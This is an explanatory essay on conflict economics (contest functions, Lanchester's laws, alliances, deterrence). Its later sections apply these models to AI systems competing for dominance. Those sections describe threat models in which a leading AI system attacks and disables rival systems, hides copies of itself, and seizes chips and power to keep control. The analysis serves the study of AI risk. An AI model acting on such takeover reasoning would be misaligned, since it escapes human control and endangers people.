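| 4 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 35.5 |

When m is below 1, extra arms bring diminishing returns, so the richer side cannot turn its whole lead into further gains. When m is above 1, the resources gained from each victory make a larger one possible. The weaker side can resist by spending a larger share of its resources on arms. With m = 2 and a resource lead of 1.25 to 1, that share has to be about 12 per cent larger than its rival's just to stop the gap from widening.

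Hirshleifer's second condition, on income, is connected to the first, because higher decisiveness (m) makes rivals spend more on arms. Suppose two equal sides compete for a prize worth 100, and each wants to keep as much as possible after paying for its arms. When both have A units of arms, one more unit raises a side's share by m/(4A). Each side stops buying when this gain, 100m/(4A), equals the cost of a unit, which is 1, so A = 25m. Each side wins 50 and keeps 50 − 25m, which is 37.5 when m is 0.5, 25 when m is 1, and nothing when m is 2. If each needs 20 to survive, they can coexist at m = 1 but not at m = 1.5, where each keeps only 12.5.

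In this calculation, both sides can coexist above m = 1 because each can always buy enough arms to match the other. If they have to buy arms with earlier winnings, as in the table, even a small lead grows.

By the same calculation, n equal rivals each have something left to live on only if the decisiveness m is less than n/(n − 1). A decisiveness of 1.1 can therefore support up to ten rivals, 1.25 up to four, and 1.5 only two. At m = 1 there is no such limit, but ten rivals competing for a prize of 100 keep only 1 each, so their number is still limited if each needs a minimum income.

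Hirshleifer expects anarchy to break down into either hierarchy, where somebody takes control, or what he calls amorphy, where nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy because their food moves too much for a territory to be worth guarding.

In *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, Hausken (2006) challenges the first condition. Hirshleifer treats each rival as a single decision-maker, but most groups consist of individuals who would rather let others do the fighting. Hausken finds that when a model includes this free-riding, rivals can coexist even when decisiveness is well above 1. High decisiveness still makes their balance easier to upset and reduces the number of groups that can survive. Free-riding unintentionally limits how much a group fights, so a rival whose members all act as one would lack that limit.

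Papazyan (2026) models many family lines that accumulate power over time, with more power raising a line's chance of winning later conflicts. A society can end in equality, in rule by a few, or in dictatorship. In large societies with unchecked competition, a few lines generally end up with the power. So when competition does not end in balance, it can leave a small group of equals who have shut out everyone else.

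The review *War and Conflict in Economics* reports that laboratory and field data often confirm the basic implications of models of this type but also raise important problems for them.

#### Can rivals disarm?

Under the usual contest function, two rivals never disarm completely. If neither has any weapons, the first to buy a single gun takes the whole prize. Hirshleifer objects that countries do sometimes live in peace, and do sometimes submit without a fight. He proposes a function of the difference between the two sides' arms:

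A's share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

where k plays the part of decisiveness. An unarmed side now keeps something. If both sides are unarmed, the first unit of arms gains k/4 of the prize, so buying it is not worthwhile if k times the value of the prize is 4 or less. With k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100, both can stay unarmed and keep 50 each.

If one side values the prize at 400 and the other values it at 100, the first buys about 66 units of arms and the second buys none. The second side still keeps 7 per cent of the prize, which leaves it better off than if it bought arms to resist.

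Hirshleifer thinks the usual function suits open battlefields with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, while the difference form suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Lanchester's conditions resemble those of the usual function. In these models, mountains, hiding places and distance help keep the peace because they keep a beaten or unarmed side from losing everything.

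### Decisiveness and Lanchester's exponent

The decisiveness parameter resembles the exponent in Lanchester's laws. Both are powers applied to a side's forces, and in both cases concentrating forces helps only when the power is above 1.

But Lanchester's exponent determines how much more effective a smaller force must be to offset its lack of numbers, and how many units the winner has left. Decisiveness, m, determines how likely the stronger side is to win, or how much it gets. In Lanchester's equations, the larger of two equally effective forces is certain to win whether the exponent is 1 or 2, so Hirshleifer treats them as the extreme case in which m is infinite. Setting m = 2 makes the formula compare the squares of the two forces, but it does not produce the square law.

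The square law also doesn't correspond to any single value of m once luck is included. When 100 men fight 80, Kearney and Martin's formula gives the larger side a 99.4 per cent chance of winning, which matches an m of about 23. That chance falls to 79 per cent when ten fight eight, which matches an m of about 6.

If effectiveness multiplies a side's arms in the contest function, doubling effectiveness always helps as much as doubling the arms, but under the square law it helps only as much as having 41 per cent more units.

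Finally, decisiveness, m, cannot be inferred from a study of battles, because Lanchester's exponent describes a battle and m describes a whole conflict. According to Vandenbroucke's *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (2023), Hirshleifer called these the "microtechnology" and "macrotechnology" of conflict. A country can win battles that follow the square law and still gain little if its enemy can retreat, rebuild or find allies. A side that wins every battle only narrowly can still win everything in the end if it can replace its losses and its enemy cannot.

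Vandenbroucke applies the aimed-fire equations, with steady reinforcements, to the entire Pacific War. The equations reproduce the overall pattern of both sides' losses in ship tonnage. In his version, which has no losses to breakdown or sickness, a stalemate is unstable, as the condition for two reinforced sides implies. The Pacific War is only one case, and its industrial imbalance was very large, so many models would probably have predicted the right winner.

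### Alliances against the strongest

The standard contest function for several rivals gives each a share equal to its A^m divided by the sum of A^m over all rivals. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that, under this function, the contest between any two rivals does not depend on what a third has. The function therefore leaves out the main threat to a leader, that the others combine against it.

The earlier forces of 100, 80 and 60 show what combining is worth. The table gives the chance that A does not win.

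| Decisiveness (m) | B and C separate | B and C combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 54% |
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 66% |

High decisiveness helps a leader pull ahead, but it also makes an alliance against the leader more valuable, because the rivals would otherwise be defeated one by one.

If B and C ally against A, they still have to agree on who does the fighting. Every shot that B fires at A also protects C, so each would like the other to bear the losses. They must also expect to share the prize afterwards. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to reduce the severity of conflict, even when members later compete over what they have won. But if managing disputes inside a group takes resources, putting everyone in one group is generally not the most efficient arrangement.

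European states took more than twenty years to stop France after its revolution. Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz in 1805 while Prussia stayed out, and then beat Prussia in 1806 before Russia could bring much help. In 1813 Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden finally joined forces and beat him at Leipzig. The balancing that Kress and colleagues describe happened much later than they assume in their model, and in the three-sided example a delay of even five minutes would have been fatal.

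### Bargaining to avoid the cost of war

War destroys part of what the rivals are fighting over, so both can usually gain by dividing it peacefully. Suppose two equal sides want a prize worth 100, and war would destroy 20 of it. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each can expect 40 from fighting, and any settlement that gives both more than 40 is better for both. They may go on arming without fighting, because a better-armed side can demand a larger share.

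Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, describe the conventional view that rivals with complete information are better off settling than fighting. The usual explanations for war are therefore that one side misjudges the other's strength or behaves irrationally.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas add another explanation. A victory can weaken a rival for years, while a settlement has to be backed by new weapons every year. Suppose each of the two sides above spends 20 a year on arms. Under a settlement, each receives 50 a year and keeps 30. If they fight in the first year, each can expect to receive 40 and keep 20 that year. From then on, the winner receives 100 a year and needs no arms, so an even chance of winning is worth 50 a year. Compared with settling, fighting gives each side 10 less in the first year but an expected 20 more in every later year, so a side that cares enough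 about the future prefers to fight.

Patience favours war here, although it is often thought to support cooperation. It does so because neither side can make a binding promise to disarm. If both could, they would save the cost of arms and have little reason to fight. A side that fears losing everything may also refuse an even bet that looks good on average.

### Retaliation that survives a first strike

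Rivals can deter each other from striking first if each could still hit back after an attack. Without that ability, any balance between them looks fragile, because one of two identical missile fleets can win without loss by firing first. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and a surprise attack destroys 90 of them. If two missiles would do more damage than the attacker could hope to gain, the remaining ten are enough to deter it.

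Nuclear deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, and the force ratio matters only if a larger attack would find more of them. Britain and France each have a few hundred nuclear warheads, against Russia's thousands, and both keep missiles at sea because submarines are hard to find. Neither the aimed-fire equations nor the usual contest function can represent this, because in both a side outnumbered ten to one is nearly helpless.

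Deterrence of this kind has weaknesses. Retaliation does a destroyed country no good, so an attacker may doubt that it will happen. The victim also has to know who attacked. A threat of total destruction is hard to believe as a response to a minor seizure of territory, so a rival may still take land in small steps. And a new way of locating submarines could remove the protection even if the number of weapons stayed the same.

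### When rivals join the winner

Weaker rivals sometimes join the strongest instead of combining against it. In 1806 sixteen German states left the Holy Roman Empire and allied with Napoleon. Italy entered the Second World War on Germany's side in June 1940, when France was already close to defeat. A state may do this to share the spoils, or because resistance looks hopeless.

In the three-sided example, suppose C joins A against B. Their 160 men destroy B's 80 and lose about 21. Even if B aims all its fire at A, A has 79 men left against C's 60, and could then destroy C and keep 51, so C is safe only if A keeps a promise not to attack it. Kress and colleagues exclude such a bargain by assuming that each side counts every rival's survivor as a loss.

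The choice therefore depends partly on whom C trusts, and partly on whether resistance could succeed. If A has 100 men, B has 50 and C has 40, then A is dominant and would defeat an alliance of B and C. C's only chance of survival is then to join A, even if A's promises are worth little. A may also win without being strong enough to beat them both, because if C expects B to give in, C has good reason to give in first. The reverse happened in 1813, when Bavaria left Napoleon's side shortly before Leipzig and other German states soon followed.

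The clearest case of failed balancing comes from ancient China. Several alliances formed against the state of Qin, but Qin repeatedly broke them up by offering members separate deals. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another. The last, Qi, had stood aside while the other five fell.

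## Competition among AI systems: balance or dominance

Qin stayed ahead long enough to fight its rivals one at a time. Some writers expect the first very capable AI system to do the same, while others expect several systems to hold each other in check. The answer depends on what kind of contest they have in mind, and there are at least three. States may fight with AI-run weapons. AI systems may attack each other's computers. Or AI systems, together with the companies and states behind them, may compete for chips, electricity and money, with the threat of force in the background.

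| Contest | Unit | Range | Terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with AI-run weapons | A drone, missile or vehicle | How far the weapon reaches | Ground, weather, jamming |
| Attacks on computers | A running copy of an AI system and its chips | Any machine it can reach over a network | Software, passwords, network layout |
| Competition for resources | A chip, a power station, a sum of money | Wherever a side can buy, build or seize | Law, borders, ownership |

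Only the first contest closely resembles the fights Lanchester described. In the second, distance hardly matters, attackers cannot reach a disconnected machine, and the defender builds the terrain. In the third, the rivals seldom destroy each other's units, so how decisive the conflict is matters more than Lanchester's exponent.

The argument for dominance is that AI systems can copy themselves easily, and the copies can coordinate closely and concentrate their attacks, so a small early lead grows. People who expect a balance answer that rivals can hide, block attacks, spread out, catch up and retaliate, and that all the systems depend on chips and power.

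### Cheap copies

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that running more copies of a program often costs little, and that this cost tends to fall as computing gets cheaper. An AI system could therefore replace its losses quickly and outnumber any rival. (This Garfinkel is not the economist who wrote with Skaperdas.)

An AI model is easy to copy but can take many chips to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives figures for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Its file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk, but the set-up that Mozilla lists for running it uses 64 or more AI chips. Someone with 6,400 chips can run at most about 100 such installations, however many copies of the file he has. Drones also have to be manufactured, even when the software is free.

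Easy copying also makes losses less permanent than in a gun battle, because the owner of a hacked machine can wipe it and restart the AI system from a backup. Repairs work like the reinforcements in Bellany's model, which make a balance stable if they are fast enough. Suppose one side has 100 machines and the other 80, and each working machine disables 0.1 enemy machines a day. If both sides repair half of their disabled machines every day, they settle at 87.5 and 62.5 working machines on average. If they repair only 5 per cent a day, the smaller side has no working machines after about 16 days, when the larger still has about 70. Easy copying therefore supports dominance only if attackers disable machines faster than defenders restore them.

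### Copies that share their weaknesses

Copies of one AI system could coordinate better than any army, because they can share what they learn within seconds and may have no conflicting interests. But they run the same software, so an attack that works on one probably works on all of them.

Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, studied this kind of weakness in ordinary armies by joining Lanchester's equations to the standard model of an epidemic. Yildiz (2014), in *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles*, extended their work to two sides that can infect each other. Each force has V vulnerable units, I infected units and R patched units, which are immune. Infected units keep fighting, but less effectively. For side B, the equations are:

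dV/dt = −σVI − ηVR − F × V/B

dI/dt = σVI − ηIR − F × I/B

dR/dt = ηVR + ηIR − F × R/B

Here σ is the rate at which the malware spreads, η is the rate at which patched units patch others, and F is the number of B's units that A destroys per period. The last term divides A's fire among the three groups in proportion to their size. Ignoring combat losses, the infection grows while σV exceeds ηR.

In one of Yildiz's examples, two equal forces of 1,000 start with 50 patched units each, and malware cuts an infected unit's effectiveness by 90 per cent. Without infection, the forces wipe each other out. If a single Red unit is infected at the start, Blue wins clearly. At the rates Yildiz chose, the malware reaches about 70 per cent of Red's remaining force within two periods, while equal forces take about seven periods to halve each other by shooting. To keep the infection from growing, Red would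 have had to patch more than 909 of its 1,000 units beforehand.

The speed of patching can matter more than the weapons. In another example, Blue's units are more than twice as effective as Red's, and without malware 742 of Blue's 1,000 units would survive. With one Blue unit infected at the start, Blue loses if its patch rate η is 0.0002 and wins if it is 0.0003.

Draeger and Öttl (2018), in *Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model*, simulated 7,150 random combinations of values for each type of scenario. Malware changed the winner in a significant share of them and tended to reduce the advantage of the stronger side. It had less effect in short fights, which ended before the malware could spread.

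This result supports balance only if skill with malware is unrelated to strength in weapons, as it was in the random draws. A developer with the best AI probably leads in both. The model also treats all units in a force as equally vulnerable, which is doubtful for an army of tanks and aircraft but quite realistic for copies of one AI system. The copies could protect themselves by running different software, but they would lose some of their close coordination.

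### Finding a way in

Drones can concentrate their fire much as riflemen do, although the exponent was only about 1.7 in simulated swarms and at most 1.3 in the recorded air campaigns. Hackers gain little by using the same flaw twice, so extra copies of an AI system help them mainly by finding flaws the defender has missed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe model this search. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds a of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs d, also at random. The attacker can then expect to have

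a × (1 − d/N)

flaws that still work. An attacker who finds twice as many flaws has twice as many to use, so numbers help in proportion rather than as a square. The table shows what happens to a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally well.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Invasions follow the same pattern in a second model. Suppose a border has ten crossing points with room for 100 units each, and an attacker needs two units to overcome each defender. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he has to guard every point equally. With 100 units on each side, the attacker gets 80 through at a single point. With 300 on each side, he gets 120 through at three points, and with 500 he gets none through.

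Defence gains the advantage only if the defender can eventually close every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defences can do this. If a ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success, then on average 0.4 missiles get through in an attack of ten, and four in an attack of 100. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

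Defenders have recently become much better at finding software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record set before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws on its own. Anthropic's partners had used it to repair software before its public release, which gave defenders a head start.

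But the count doesn't show how many flaws remain, so nobody knows which half of the table describes today's software. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, although people and AI systems write new code every day. On the other hand, if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the table suggests.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attack and nine that it favours defence, and considered how AI might change each. He also considered how AI might change 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict that Healey, Jervis and Nandrajog had collected. He lists 44 likely effects and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

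Two of the arguments on his list, that attackers need only one success and that they must get through all the defences, can both be true even though they seem to contradict each other. If a network has five layers of defence and each stops half of all attacks, an attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. Someone who attacks 100 such networks has a 96 per cent chance of breaking into at least one. That is enough for a criminal who will rob anybody, but an AI system seeking dominance has to break into particular rivals, so it would need to try repeatedly without being caught.

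### Hiding and spreading out

CNA (2024), an American research organisation that advises the US Navy, describes a model in which an intruder's total chance of detection kept rising, however skilled the intruder was. Any cumulative chance rises with time, so what matters is how fast. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent a day, the total reaches 26 per cent after 30 days and 63 per cent after 100. CNA suggests that an intruder may therefore do best to act quickly and leave. Concealment inside a rival's network helps a sudden strike more than a long campaign.

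A weaker AI system might also survive by hiding. If the system is a 1.56-terabyte file, its owner can easily store copies in many places, so destroying every copy would be very hard. The chips and power supply needed to run it are much harder to hide than the file. A stored copy that nobody runs cannot fight, earn money or improve, so dispersing copies does more to help a system survive than to preserve a balance of power.

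### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, use the name "polarity problem" for the question of whether one superintelligent AI system or several will shape the future. In the simplest model in their draft paper, two AI systems become able to act one after the other. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence. The outcome depends on three quantities:

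- attack time, which the first system needs to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time, which the second needs to prepare a defence
- lag, which is how far the second is behind the first.

The first system disables the second permanently if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose one AI system needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and a second needs 20 days to prepare a defence. If the second starts five days after the first, its defence is ready on day 25 and both survive. If it starts 15 days after, its defence is not ready until day 35, five days after the attack. When defence takes longer to prepare than attack, the first system wins even with almost no lead.

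Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that the lag is probably months, while attack and defence take days. They put the chance of dominance at 92 per cent or more, but this figure follows from probabilities they chose to illustrate the model. They also think attack is probably faster than defence, since cybersecurity research suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, that advantage could reverse as AI makes both sides much better at finding flaws.

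Numbers have no direct effect in this model. A successful attack disables the rival permanently, and a completed defence stops every attack. The model is therefore closer to Hughes's missile fleets, where the side that fires first can win without loss, than to Lanchester's equations. If the model is right, one AI system could become dominant even if the square law never applies to AI.

Additional rivals make dominance harder. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of ten rivals, and each attempt is independent, it has only a 35 per cent chance of disabling all ten. But if all ten run similar software, one flaw may let the attacker disable them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect greater variety among AI systems to favour balance.

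### How long leads last

Researchers have measured lags between AI developers, but not yet between the kind of systems the polarity model describes. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder, a news site, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

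Followers are further behind than these changes suggest. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind frontier models in hacking skill, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

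HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the latest figures, which come from the engineer Sebastian Raschka. When the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December 2026 it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Lags measured on release days therefore understate how far behind followers usually are.

Closed AI models' lead over open ones has shrunk and grown, but it has not kept widening. In November 2024, TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported Epoch AI's estimate that open models were about a year behind. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that closed models' lead in benchmark scores fell from about 8 points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then grew to 3.3 points.

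This is good evidence against the claim that a lead in AI capability automatically grows. But the followers caught up in peacetime, when they could buy chips, hire people and learn from their rivals' products. A leader willing to attack them might have stopped them from catching up.

A lead of a few weeks could also be long enough. If the second system is seven weeks behind and needs ten days to prepare a defence, it survives only if an attack takes more than 59 days. With a lag of four months, the attack would have to take more than 130 days. (Seven weeks at the top is not quite the same as a seven-week lag, since the second-best system may be only slightly worse.)

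Frequent changes of leader may still help keep the peace. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an AI system that doesn't know whether it is in the lead has more reason to defend itself than to attack. Public rankings don't remove this uncertainty, because developers can have better models than the ones they have released.

### Retaliation

Even a leader that expects to win may hold back if failure would do it enough harm. In a later version of their model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the leader compares the expected results of attacking its rival and leaving it alone. If, for example, the leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50, it attacks when its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If retaliation reduces the value of a failed attack to zero, that threshold rises to 60 per cent.

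In the model, a rival can retaliate only if the attack fails. Nuclear submarines let a state retaliate even after a defeat, so they are the strongest reason to expect a balance in the first contest, as long as AI doesn't make them easy to find. AI systems that fight only over computer networks have no obvious equivalent.

Maintaining a balance can take a lot of resources. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then need many weapons to deter each other, and their wars are large when deterrence fails. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and shorter.

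Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless think a balance would be safer for people. If one AI system in ten shares humanity's values, a single winner has a 10 per cent chance of sharing them, while a large group would probably include some allies. This argument assumes that the systems' values are largely independent. If developers train them by similar methods, their values may all be flawed in the same way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could become casualties of a long war between AI systems.

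### Chips and power

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects several AI systems to compete, partly because hardware limits growth and extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If doubling a system's chips makes it less than twice as capable, a richer rival's lead in capability grows more slowly than its lead in spending.

Scarcity may favour balance less than it seems to. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the second system lags the first by 51, so the attacker narrowly wins. If a shortage makes attack and defence each take 50 per cent longer, the attack takes 150 days, the defence is ready after 126, and both systems survive. But this assumes that the shortage doesn't also delay the second system's development. If the lag grows by 50 per cent too, the defence is ready after 151.5 days and the attacker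 wins again.

Rivals can also seize or cut off an AI system's chips and electricity. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, counts access to computing power among the things that determine military strength. A large data centre cannot be hidden, and an AI system that defeats every rival online still needs somebody to guard its power supply. The system would therefore need to control physical resources, or have the cooperation of the people who do, to keep its dominance over networks.

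In the third contest, a developer with more chips can earn more money and buy more chips. Under Hirshleifer's conditions, rivals can coexist if this advantage brings diminishing returns and each still earns enough to survive. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI, yet no developer has gained a lasting lead in capability. This could mean returns diminish, or only that the rivals increased their spending together.

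### Measured and assumed quantities

| Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Lag between developers | Measured for released models, in peacetime |
| Software flaws | Disclosures counted, remaining flaws unknown |
| Share of attack drones stopped | Reported by Ukraine, mostly for drones that are not autonomous |
| Exponent for fights between swarms | Simulated only |
| Spread and patch rates of malware in battle | Assumed |
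| Decisiveness of conflict between AI systems | Assumed |
| Attack time and defence time | Assumed |

Even the cost of a cyber attack is very uncertain. Lohn mentions estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million.

The AI Security Institute's tests come closest to measuring attack time. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best closed models nearly completed it in the tests that The Decoder describes, but the network had no active defenders, and a rival AI system would be a much harder target. If attacks on well-defended networks also turn out to take days, a seven-week lead would be more than enough to win. Rivals would then survive only if people had built their defences before either system could attack.
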